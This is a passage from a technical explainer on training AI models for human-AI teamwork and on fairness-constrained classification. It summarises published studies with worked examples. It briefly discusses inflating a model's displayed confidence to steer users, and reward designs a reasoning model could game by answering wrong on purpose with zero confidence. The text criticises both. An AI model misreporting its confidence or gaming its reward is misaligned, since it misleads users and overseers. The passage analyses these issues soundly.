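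Stochasticity is how far the description fails to separate errors from successes. Two probabilities measure it, where $f$ means that a case fits the description:

$$P(\text{error}\mid f)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{error}\mid\text{not }f)$$

For a clean boundary these are 1 and 0. Real boundaries are less clean because a simple model may misclassify some cases near its decision boundary, the model may use inputs that the user cannot see, or the outcome may depend on something nobody recorded.

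The researchers tested both properties with 25 players per condition in CAJA, the assembly-line game in which players accept or override an AI called Marvin. In one game Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One player first learned to override small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later worked out that colour did not matter.

Teams scored lower when the description of Marvin's errors had two groups than when it had one. They also tended to score lower when the objects had more visible features. But adding conditions to a single group raised scores, even though this made the description longer, because the errors became more specific.

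For stochasticity, the researchers compared four pairs of error probabilities:

| Error probability, object fits the description | Error probability, other objects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Players learned when to trust Marvin |
| 0.85 | 0 | Players learned, with more difficulty |
| 0.7 | 0 | Players learned, but often fewer than half trusted Marvin when it was right |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | Little learning; about half chose correctly throughout |

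Errors on both sides of the boundary did the most harm, partly because of the payoffs. Accepting paid only when Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. In the last condition, Marvin was correct on 85% of the objects outside the description, so accepting those earned 1 cent on average instead of 4. Even with a perfect tally of 100 such objects, a player's estimate of Marvin's accuracy would have a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so players could hardly have told 85% from 80%.

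Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who were not trying. This may have removed some who tried and failed, in which case learning an error boundary is harder than the results suggest.

### Measuring both properties with a small tree

In 2018, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz used decision trees to predict and display a model's errors for debugging. A developer can use the same technique to estimate parsimony and stochasticity:

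1. Run the model on held-out cases and mark each answer as right or wrong.
2. Fit a small decision tree that predicts the wrong answers from inputs the user can see.
3. Flag every end point of the tree where the error rate is too high for the user to accept the model's answer. With CAJA's payoffs, that means above 20%.
4. Count the groups and conditions that lead to the flagged end points. This measures parsimony.
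5. Measure the error rates inside and outside the flagged groups on a second set of held-out cases. This measures stochasticity.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 insurance claims wrong, and the developer compares two descriptions of the errors:

| Description | Claims it covers | Errors among them | Error rate inside | Error rate outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign currency | 150 | 75 | 50% | 2.9% |
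| Foreign currency and over €5,000 | 80 | 68 | 85% | 3.5% |

With the longer description, the clerk makes 70 fewer checks but misses seven more errors. Which description is better depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed error does.

The developer can also give the description to users. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes showing people how a model performs on subgroups of cases. This makes errors easier to anticipate without retraining the model, but only if the errors have a pattern that someone can describe.

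### Training for predictable errors

When two models are about equally accurate, Bansal and colleagues recommend the one whose errors are less stochastic. If that model is slightly less accurate, the developer has to weigh the lost accuracy against the mistakes that users would avoid. The paper leaves building these properties into training for future work, as does the Microsoft guidance for engineers. Methods that optimise either property directly are still hard to find.

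Tree regularisation is a possible starting point. A developer could fit the tree to the model's errors instead of its predictions and otherwise train in the same way. However, training could reduce this penalty by adding errors, because more errors can make the boundary between right and wrong predictions cleaner. In the example above, getting the other 12 large foreign-currency claims wrong would raise the error rate inside the description from 85% to 100%. The penalty would therefore need a limit on total error, and possibly on the error rate of each group of people, so that the errors don't all fall on one group.

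*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors paper on mental models and team performance, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) searches for short programs that explain the mistakes of people and of reasoning models, and trains classifiers to tell the two apart. If people and models make different mistakes, users cannot predict a model's mistakes from their own.

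### A loss based on the team's result

Another approach is to train for the quality of the joint decision. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), assume that a person either accepts the model's answer or solves the case alone. A correct decision adds 1 to the score and a mistake subtracts $\beta$. A person who solves the case is right with probability $a$, and the effort subtracts $k$ ($\lambda$ in the paper).

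If the model's confidence $q$ is accurate, accepting its answer is worth $q-\beta(1-q)$ on average. Solving the case is worth $a-\beta(1-a)-k$. A rational person therefore accepts when

$$q\;\ge\;a-\frac{k}{1+\beta}$$

For a person who is always right, with $k=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the threshold is 0.75, because solving is worth $1-0.5=0.5$ and accepting an answer with 75% confidence is also worth $0.75-0.25=0.5$. The same formula gives CAJA's threshold of 80% with $a=1$, $k=1$ and $\beta=4$ (the 16-cent penalty divided by the 4-cent reward).

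The team's utility on one case is then

$$\psi=\begin{cases}(1+\beta)\,p_y-\beta&\text{if } q\ge a-\dfrac{k}{1+\beta}\\[2mm](1+\beta)\,a-\beta-k&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $p_y$ is the model's probability for the true answer. Training minimises $-\psi$, averaged over the examples.

Below the threshold, $\psi$ does not depend on the exact probability, because the person will solve the case anyway. Log loss still changes there, with a slope of size $1/p_y$. This is 2 at a probability of 0.5 and 1.1 at 0.9, so training often pushes harder on uncertain cases than on those where the person will follow the advice. This does no harm if the model can learn every case well, but a simpler model may have to do worse on some cases to improve others.

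Suppose two models report accurate confidence. The first has 95% confidence on half the cases and 70% on the rest, so it is right 82.5% of the time. The second has 95% confidence on 70% of the cases and 50% on the rest, so it is right 81.5% of the time. With the values above, accepting an answer with 95% confidence is worth 0.9 and solving the case oneself is worth 0.5. If the person accepts the 95% answers and solves the other cases, the first model gives the team $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=0.70$ per case. The second gives $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.5=0.78$, although it is less accurate.

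### Small gains and lower payoffs

Bansal and colleagues compared this loss with log loss on two artificial datasets and four real ones. Training from random weights failed because the model started out uncertain about most cases, and the team loss is flat for uncertain predictions. They therefore started from a model already trained with log loss.

The table shows results for their linear models on the four real datasets and on artificial data designed to illustrate the problem, averaged over 50 splits. Expected utility is the average of $\psi$. Realised utility is the payoff the team would actually get from the right and wrong answers. The first figure in each cell is for log loss and the second for the team loss.

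| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected utility | Realised utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | 72.9%, 48.2% | 0.487, 0.500 | 0.575, 0.500 |
| German credit | 75.4%, 73.9% | 0.529, 0.529 | 0.594, 0.575 |
| Recidivism | 66.9%, 49.9% | 0.485, 0.500 | 0.520, 0.500 |
| MIMIC-III mortality | 88.1%, 87.7% | 0.694, 0.760 | 0.800, 0.765 |
| Artificial | 85.8%, 69.3% | 0.524, 0.626 | 0.593, 0.654 |

Expected utility rose on three of the four real datasets, but the gains for credit and recidivism were tiny. Realised utility fell on all four, and did so again with small neural networks. On the FICO data, the linear model learned to make uncertain predictions in every case, so every decision was left to the person and the team's utility was 0.5, the same as the person's alone. With the original model, it was 0.575.

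The formula probably explains part of the mismatch. Suppose that 80% of a group of similar cases have the label "yes". Accepting "yes" for all of them yields $0.8-0.2=0.6$. But if the model outputs the calibrated probability of 0.8, the average $\psi$ is only $0.8\times0.6-0.2\times0.6=0.36$, less than the 0.5 for leaving the cases to the person. If the model outputs a probability of 1, the average rises to 0.6. Above the threshold, the formula therefore rewards certainty, although the researchers describe expected utility as encouraging calibrated confidence.

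To check whether poor optimisation caused the mismatch, they searched exhaustively for the best linear model on versions of the data with two inputs, but the mismatch remained. When they searched directly for the highest realised utility, the gains on new data were at most 0.007 for the real datasets, and two of the four results were slightly worse than with log loss.

The gain also depends on the person's accuracy and the penalty for a mistake. On the FICO data, the gain in expected utility was 0.133 for a person who is right 80% of the time and 0.013 for one who is always right. As the penalty for a mistake rose from 1 to 5, the gain fell from 0.066 to zero on MIMIC-III but rose from zero to 0.118 on the German credit data.

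Bansal and colleagues did not test the method with people, whose accuracy may vary from case to case and who may not follow the threshold exactly. The researchers suggest replacing the confidence threshold with the user's mental model, so that the loss is constant wherever the user would not trust the advice. They also warn that accepting every confident answer without thought can be dangerous, because a model may fail in ways nobody has seen.

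### Letting the system hand over cases

In learning to defer, which Mozannar and Sontag studied in 2020, the system decides which cases to give to a person. In its simplest form, training minimises the average of

$$(1-r_i)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{model wrong on } i]+r_i\,\bigl(\mathbb{1}[\text{person wrong on } i]+k\bigr)$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the system hands over case $i$ and 0 if it keeps it, and $k$ is the cost of the person's time, measured in mistakes. Like other counts of errors, this needs a smooth surrogate.

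Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar's work on learning to complement humans, also from 2020, similarly aims for a model whose strengths make up for the person's weaknesses. Training also accounts for the cost of asking the person. Suppose two types of case are equally common, and the person is right on 95% of the first type and 60% of the second. One model is right on 90% of the first type and 70% of the second, while another is right on 75% and 85%. Both models are 80% accurate alone. If the person takes the first type and the model takes the second, the team is right 82.5% of the time with the first model and 90% with the second.

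Deferral suits work in which the system may decide some cases without a person, which some laws do not allow for high-stakes decisions. Bansal and colleagues point out that even where this is allowed, users decide for themselves when to trust the answers the system does give, so a developer may still need to train the model with that in mind.

### Training on how people use advice

People's use of advice also depends on how sure they are of their own judgement. Mahmood, Lu and Yin, in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (2024), assume that a person ignores the model when their self-confidence $C$ is above a threshold and follows it otherwise. The threshold may vary between people and occasions. If $F(C)$ is the probability that it lies below $C$, the expected team loss on one case is

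$$F(C)\times\text{person's loss}+\bigl(1-F(C)\bigr)\times\text{model's loss}$$

Training cannot change the first part, so the best approach is to weight each training example by $1-F(C)$, the probability that the person will follow the advice. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the weight is $1-C$. An example on which people are 40% confident then counts six times as much as one on which they are 90% confident.

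These weights depend only on people, so a developer can calculate them before training and use ordinary log loss. Bansal and colleagues could not do this because their approach depends on the model's confidence, which changes during training. When they tried updating weights repeatedly, training tended to oscillate.

Mahmood and colleagues tested the method on photographs of five easy objects, such as churches and golf balls, and five dog breeds. They first asked 206 people to classify images from the training set without help, and used their agreement on each image as a stand-in for self-confidence. A network then estimated this agreement for the remaining images. In the main experiment, 130 people each classified 18 new images with advice from either an ordinary model or the behaviour-aware one.

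| Images | Ordinary model alone | Behaviour-aware model alone | Team, ordinary model | Team, behaviour-aware model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The behaviour-aware model was less accurate alone, but people and the model performed better as a team. Most of the gain came from the dogs. On objects, people seemed to ignore the model's poor advice. The four-point gain there is insignificant according to the paper's text but significant according to its table.

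The best team was only two points more accurate than the ordinary model working alone, which was 73% accurate. This smaller gain is the one that matters to an organisation. The researchers had also stopped training both models early, because fully trained ones would have been so accurate that people could add little. The experiment is good evidence that weighting can improve a team when people and the model have similar accuracy, but a fully trained model working alone would probably have beaten both teams here.

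The method also offers little help to people who are confidently wrong, because it gives those cases a low weight. In simulations, the team still gained when people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and the gain was largest when people and the ordinary model had similar strengths. An average level of confidence may not suit every user. In the doctoral dissertation *Building Human-Aware AI*, Narayanan (2026) concludes that modelling differences between people can improve how AI systems assist them.

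### Changing the confidence that users see

A developer can also influence a team's decisions by changing the model's stated confidence without changing its answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues reported in 2022 that miscalibrated confidence can improve these decisions.

The threshold formula shows how this could happen. With $a=1$, $k=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, a person should accept answers with at least 75% confidence. Suppose a cautious user accepts only those with a stated confidence of 90% or more. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected value of 0.6 if the user accepts it and 0.5 if they solve the case themselves. Displaying "92%" instead of "80%" would lead the user to accept the answer, raising the expected value by 0.1.

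The objection is that this misinforms the user. Someone who believes the figure may use it for other decisions, such as whether to order another medical test. The change can also harm a user who was already using the right threshold. If the system displays 80% for an answer that is right 70% of the time, that user accepts it and gets 0.4 on average instead of 0.5. Anyone who checks the results will find that answers marked "92%" are right only 80% of the time, and may trust the system less.

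An honest alternative is to show the true confidence with a separate recommendation to accept or check the answer. The user can then follow the recommendation without being misled about the model's accuracy.

### Rewarding language models for honest confidence

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model is sure of, and declining to answer earns as little as a mistake. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state a confidence $q$ as well, and use the reward

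$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-\bigl(q-\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\bigr)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the result. At 90% confidence, a correct answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, $p^2$, by stating a confidence of $q=p$. For $p=0.6$, stating $q=0.6$ gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating $q=1$ gives 0.2. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the reward also favours the answer most likely to be right.

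Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with log loss brings the problem back. If the best answer to a question is right half the time, giving that answer with 50% confidence would earn $0.5-0.693=-0.193$ on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1.

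Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the passages needed to answer, so the model could not always know the answer. The next table gives accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The separate classifier is a second language model trained to estimate whether an answer is right.

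| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | Six other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. Prompting the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward still had an error of 0.09 when it skipped that analysis, and its output was less than half as long.

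In a separate test on mathematics, the calibration reward cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10, no better than the separate classifier. Adding a short round of training on written examples of uncertainty analysis lowered it to 0.08. But the extra training reduced accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, from 50.9% with the calibration reward alone.

Good calibration alone does not make errors predictable, since a well-calibrated model can state the same confidence for every answer. AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, is a better measure of predictability. On HotpotQA, it was 0.69 with the calibration reward and 0.50 with the correctness reward. Even with the calibration reward, many wrong answers received higher confidence than correct ones.

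Confidence was also much less reliable on unfamiliar questions. The model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, and the average calibration error on the six other datasets was 21 percentage points. A user who accepts answers at 75% confidence could therefore find that only about half of them are right.

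## Training a classifier under fairness constraints

A model's errors can be easy to predict and still fall mostly on one group of people, as with the insurance model that failed on every foreign-currency claim. Fair classification is meant to prevent this by limiting how far a model's decisions may differ between groups, which are usually defined by a protected attribute such as race or sex. Before training, the developer has to choose which difference to limit.

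### Fairness criteria and why they conflict

Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of every group. Equalised odds requires it to approve the same share of the people whose true label is "yes", and the same share of those whose true label is "no". With $\hat Y$ for the decision, $Y$ for the label and $S$ for the group, the two definitions are

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid S=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid S=b)$$

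$$P(\hat Y=1\mid S=a,\,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid S=b,\,Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

A third criterion, sufficiency, requires a decision to carry the same information in every group. Among approved people, the share whose true label is "yes" must be the same in each group, and the same must hold among refused people. The example of an invented lender shows how the three criteria differ.

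| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved and would default | 10 | 16 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 50% | 32% |
| Share of repayers approved | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 20% | 20% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

These decisions satisfy equalised odds but neither of the other criteria. No adjustment can satisfy all three while the groups repay at different rates. If a share $r$ of a group would repay, and the model approves a share $t$ of repayers and $f$ of defaulters, it approves $tr+f(1-r)$ of the group. When $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups but $r$ is not, the approval rates match only if $t=f$, so the model's decisions do not distinguish repayers from defaulters. Equalised odds and sufficiency can both hold for a useful model only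 if it makes no errors. Demographic parity and sufficiency cannot both hold, because together they imply equal repayment rates. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for a trade-off among the criteria and accuracy.

Demographic parity has two known flaws. It permits a model that is accurate for one group and approves people at random in the other, as long as it approves the same share of each group. It also rules out a perfect model whenever the groups' true rates of the predicted outcome differ. In the Adult dataset, a common benchmark based on census records, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000 a year, so a perfect predictor of high income would violate demographic parity.

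The case for demographic parity is strongest when the labels are suspect. If loan officers used to refuse women who would have repaid, a model with equal error rates for men and women, measured against those old decisions, would preserve the bias. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses a looser version of demographic parity, the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. The lender's ratio is 32 to 50, or 64%.

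### The covariance constraint

Approval rates, like other rates, give gradient descent no useful slope. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, use a surrogate, the covariance between the protected attribute and each person's signed distance from the decision boundary. Their training problem for a linear model is

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad -c\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(z_i-\bar z)\,\theta^\top x_i\;\le\; c$$

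Here $z_i$ is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other, $\bar z$ is its average, and $\theta^\top x_i$ is the model's score for person $i$, which serves as the distance. The model approves anyone whose score is at least 0. The covariance is linear in the weights, so a convex problem such as logistic regression stays convex when the constraint is added, and a solver can find the best model that satisfies the constraint.

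The developer can also reverse the problem, minimising the covariance while letting the loss exceed its unconstrained minimum by at most a fraction $\gamma$ of that minimum. Zafar and colleagues designed this version for the "business necessity" clause in US law. In their account, the clause lets an employer justify a difference in outcomes by performance needs, but only the smallest difference those needs allow.

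*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) shows that the constraint amounts to limiting the difference between the groups' average scores. With two groups of equal size, the covariance is a quarter of that difference. The following cases have two people in each group.

| Distances, group 0 | Distances, group 1 | Covariance | Approved, group 0 | Approved, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
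| −1, 1 | 1, 3 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| −1, 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| −1, 1 | −1, 3 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |

The first two rows have the same approval rates, but only the first breaks a strict limit on the covariance. In the second row, one very high score in group 0 offsets the other person's refusal, so the covariance is zero even though the approval rates are 50% and 100%. In the third row, the approval rates are equal but the covariance is not zero. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, found that many relaxed constraints still allow a model to be "surprisingly unfair".

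A model can also meet any limit above zero by shrinking its weights. Dividing every weight by ten divides the covariance by ten without changing any decisions. The log loss discourages this, because smaller weights make correct predictions less confident, but perhaps not enough. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) describes a test in which the best model under approximations by Zafar and colleagues had all its weights close to zero. A model with all its weights at zero treats everyone alike because it ignores all information about them. Limiting the decisions more directly left many people's scores close to zero, where slight changes could flip decisions and break parity on new data.

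Zafar and colleagues tested logistic regression and support vector machines on 45,222 people from the Adult dataset and 41,188 clients of a bank, using five random splits of each dataset. On the training data, approval rates became more equal as covariance fell, and were equal at zero covariance, so the mismatch in the second row above did not arise there. The researchers observed this relation but could not derive it. They describe the loss of accuracy as often small. Constraining race did not equalise approvals for the category "Other", which contained only 353 people, too few to estimate the covariance reliably.

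### Turning constraints into example costs

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) limits the decisions themselves. For demographic parity, each group's approval rate must be within $\varepsilon$ of the overall rate. One group may be $\varepsilon$ above it and another $\varepsilon$ below, so two groups can differ by up to twice the limit the developer sets, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) warns.

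The method reduces the constrained problem to a series of ordinary ones:

1. Give every constraint a multiplier. The initial multipliers cancel out, so the first model is an unconstrained one.
2. Convert the multipliers into an extra cost for approving a member of each group.
3. Train a model on those costs with any standard learner that accepts example weights.
4. Count the new model's approvals in each group, and increase the multipliers of the constraints it violates relative to the others.
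5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the average of all the models so far is close enough to the best solution.

For demographic parity, the extra cost of approving a member of group $a$ is

$$\delta_a=\frac{\lambda_a}{p_a}-\sum_b\lambda_b$$

where $p_a$ is the group's share of the examples and $\lambda_a$ is its net multiplier, which is positive when the method needs to lower the group's approval rate. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, the model approves too many people from A, and the multipliers are 0.1 for A and 0 for B. The extra cost is then 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. An ordinary mistake costs 1, and the weight of an example is the difference between the costs of its two possible decisions.

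| Example | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repays | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Group A, defaults | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Group B, repays | −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Group B, defaults | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The training loss now gives a larger penalty for approving defaulters from group A and for refusing repayers from group B. For someone with a probability $q$ of repaying, approval has the lower expected loss when $q$ is above $(1+\delta_a)/2$. If the model's inputs include each person's group, the threshold is 55% for group A and 45% for group B.

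The method enforces equalised odds in the same way, with a separate penalty for each combination of group and label. It cannot enforce sufficiency, because that criterion is defined over people who received the same decision, and the model determines who those people are.

The output is a randomised classifier, which draws one of the trained models for each decision, as the mixtures from proxy-Lagrangian training do. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it is nearly the most accurate mixture that satisfies the constraints, with a larger margin of error for groups with fewer examples. *AL-CoLe* (2025) calls this randomisation impractical. In its tests, a single model trained with the Augmented Lagrangian method matched the accuracy and fairness of a randomised classifier.

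Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that returns a single model. It tries a grid of fairness penalties and keeps the model with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. On test data, it performed very similarly to the randomised version. But with four groups, the grid needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which takes too much computation.

They tested the main method with logistic regression and boosted trees on four datasets:

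- Adult, with 48,842 people;
- 7,918 COMPAS records on reoffending;
- 20,649 law students, for whom the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam;
- 60,420 people from a Dutch census, for whom the task was to predict who had a prestigious occupation.

Almost every method in the comparison removed much or all of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The exception was the Dutch census data, where error rose the most in relative terms. The reductions method matched or beat the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighting the training examples once, before training, often left a substantial disparity. Correcting the outputs after training removed the disparity but sometimes produced more errors than the reductions method.

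### Setting thresholds after training

If constrained training amounts to setting a different threshold for each group, as in the calculation with thresholds of 55% and 45%, a developer could instead train one model for accuracy and then choose the thresholds. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this idea on 11,000 models. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to this method because they usually required it to make error rates exactly equal across groups while allowing rival methods a gap, and because the rival methods often started from different underlying models.

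To remove the first problem, they wrote a linear programme that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap $r$ in equalised odds. For the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a trained model, fair or not, and chooses the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible with no fairness limit. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

The main tests used five prediction tasks from a US census survey, each with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records and four racial groups. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learner and fairness method with 50 random settings each. They unprocessed all the models on validation data, selected the most accurate one, and set its thresholds for every permitted gap. On test data, this model matched or beat all 1,000 originals at every level of fairness, within the margin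 of error. The result was the same with only the two largest groups, and on a sixth dataset, about health care.

On the income task, the most accurate model's error rates differed by up to 38 percentage points between racial groups, so the thresholds had to correct a large disparity. The reductions method took about ten times as long to train as the boosted trees it used, whereas setting thresholds requires no retraining.

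Cruz and Hardt's study is the strongest evidence against putting fairness constraints into training, but it covers only equalised odds and tabular data. Thresholds come close to the best possible result when the model's scores are close to the true probabilities, which boosted trees can probably achieve on such data. The selected model used boosted trees in all five census tasks, so the results are weaker evidence for a developer who must deploy a simpler model, such as a short decision tree. In three of the five tasks, the selected model had also come from a fairness method, so ordinary training did not always provide the best scores. The thresholds also work only if the system has access to each person's group when it makes a decision.

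### Benchmarks of training-time methods

Kliachkin and colleagues compared several ways to train a small neural network to predict which of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000. The network was not given race as an input. The constraint limited the difference in log loss between white and non-white people. The table shows averages over ten runs on test data. The last three columns show how far the decisions are from each criterion, where 0 is ideal.

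| Training method | Error | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 20.9% | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 |
| Fixed penalty | 21.1% | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, smoothed | 22.3% | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.057 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 |

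The smoothed method, which discourages abrupt changes to the weights, improved all three measures and reduced the equalised odds measure by 30%. Its error rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than that of training without a fairness term. The plain Augmented Lagrangian method came closest to demographic parity, but its sufficiency measure worsened, more than tripling, although it had improved slightly on the training data.

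The switching method reduces the loss when the model meets the constraint and reduces the violation when it does not. It met the constraint best in training, but its decisions scored worse on all three criteria than those of the network with no fairness term, probably because the constraint applied to the groups' average loss, which is another surrogate for what happens to people.

In a second test, on five categories of marital status in Virginia, the constrained methods and a tuned penalty performed about equally well, but the penalty needed more tuning, as Ramirez and colleagues would predict. Kliachkin and colleagues add that no existing algorithm has guarantees for this kind of problem. They did not compare these methods with group thresholds, so their results do not contradict those of Cruz and Hardt.

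*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on synthetic records, generated to resemble real ones while limiting what they reveal about any individual. Training-time methods preserved accuracy, but their fairness gains were modest and inconsistent. Of these, only the reductions method improved fairness consistently, and it did so by less than methods that changed the data before training or the outputs afterwards.

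*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a final layer to the network that changes a batch of predictions as little as possible while keeping the gap between group averages within a limit. With a limit of 0.05, two equally large groups with averages of 0.60 and 0.40 would move to 0.525 and 0.475. The network trains with this layer in place, so it can adapt to the correction. The paper reports relative accuracy gains of typically 2–5% over a simpler projection method, and larger gains over Lagrangian training. If the predictions are then turned into yes-or-no decisions, groups with equal averages can still have different approval rates, as with the covariance constraint.

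### Levelling down

All these methods can reach equality by making the better-off group worse off. Suppose a screening model finds 90 of 100 cancers in one group and 70 of 100 in another. If it found only 70 in each, the groups would have equal recall, but 20 more cancers would be missed and nobody would benefit. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They argue that making one group worse off without helping the disadvantaged group defeats the purpose of equality law and can rarely be justified in practice.

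Nothing in the objective prevents levelling down when it meets the constraint with the least loss of accuracy. In the bank data used by Zafar and colleagues, 34% of clients under 25 or over 60 had signed up for a savings product, compared with 10% of the rest. When they maximised accuracy under a fairness constraint, the classifiers made the two groups' rates of "yes" predictions more equal only by changing predictions for the under-25s and over-60s from "yes" to "no".

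Setting a separate threshold for each group can have the same effect. Cruz and Hardt note that requiring exactly equal error rates may keep every group but one below its best accuracy, because some decisions about those groups have to be made at random. In their illustration, letting error rates differ by five percentage points removed the need for random decisions.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor for every group instead of limiting the gap between groups. With a minimum recall of 85%, the screening model would have to find 15 more cancers in the second group and could leave the first group's recall at 90%. Cotter and colleagues used this kind of constraint when they required 95% recall in each of 16 countries. A minimum recall needs to be paired with another constraint, such as a limit on false alarms, because a model that flags everyone has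 100% recall.

Other approaches also protect the worst-off group without requiring equality. Bounded group loss, described in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), minimises the overall loss with a limit on each group's loss. Minimax fairness minimises the highest group error. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) found a smooth trade-off between the highest group error and the overall error in tests on bank marketing data. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that minimax fairness treats harm as a lack of accuracy, whereas floors can also apply to recall or the share of people selected.

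A developer can also specify the desired outcome more exactly. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) trains models to reach a specific prediction rate for each group, so the targets, rather than the optimiser, determine which group's rate changes. Zafar and colleagues constrained individual decisions so that the model could not refuse anyone in the better-off group whom the unconstrained model had approved. The model then had to approve more people from both groups and was less accurate at the same ratio of approval rates.

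Floors do not resolve every fairness problem. If a clinic can invite only 200 people for further tests, inviting more from one group means inviting fewer from another. One group's loss then benefits the other, so it is not the pointless kind of loss that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise. A floor also allows a gap between groups to remain, which may be acceptable in screening but not in hiring, where applicants compete for the same jobs.

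### Using the protected attribute

The choice between constrained training and group thresholds may depend more on law than on accuracy. US law, as Zafar and colleagues describe it, distinguishes disparate treatment, where a decision depends partly on a person's protected attribute, from disparate impact, where outcomes disproportionately hurt one group. Removing the attribute from the inputs avoids disparate treatment but not disparate impact, because other inputs, such as a postcode, can carry much of the same information. Correcting the impact with a different threshold for each group is disparate treatment, because decisions then depend on the attribute again.

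| Method | Group needed in training or tuning | Group needed for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance constraint | Yes | No |
| Reductions | Yes | No |
| Group thresholds | Yes | Yes |

Constrained training thus has an advantage that Cruz and Hardt did not measure in their comparison. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure it either, because they gave every method the protected attribute as an input to keep their comparison fair.

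A model that cannot use the attribute has to rely on inputs correlated with it. In the lending example with thresholds of 55% and 45%, suppose that 80% of the people with a certain set of inputs belong to group A. The average extra penalty for approving them is $0.8\times0.1-0.2\times0.1=0.06$, so the best threshold for all of them is 53%. Members of group B with those inputs then face a stricter threshold than the ordinary 50%, although the constraint was meant to help their group. Whether a court would treat such a model as neutral is a legal question.

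Constrained training requires a record of each person's group in the training data, and many organisations do not have these records. Without them, an organisation also cannot check directly whether its model treats the groups equally. Agarwal and colleagues left training without such records as an open problem.

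## Building risk models for clinical use

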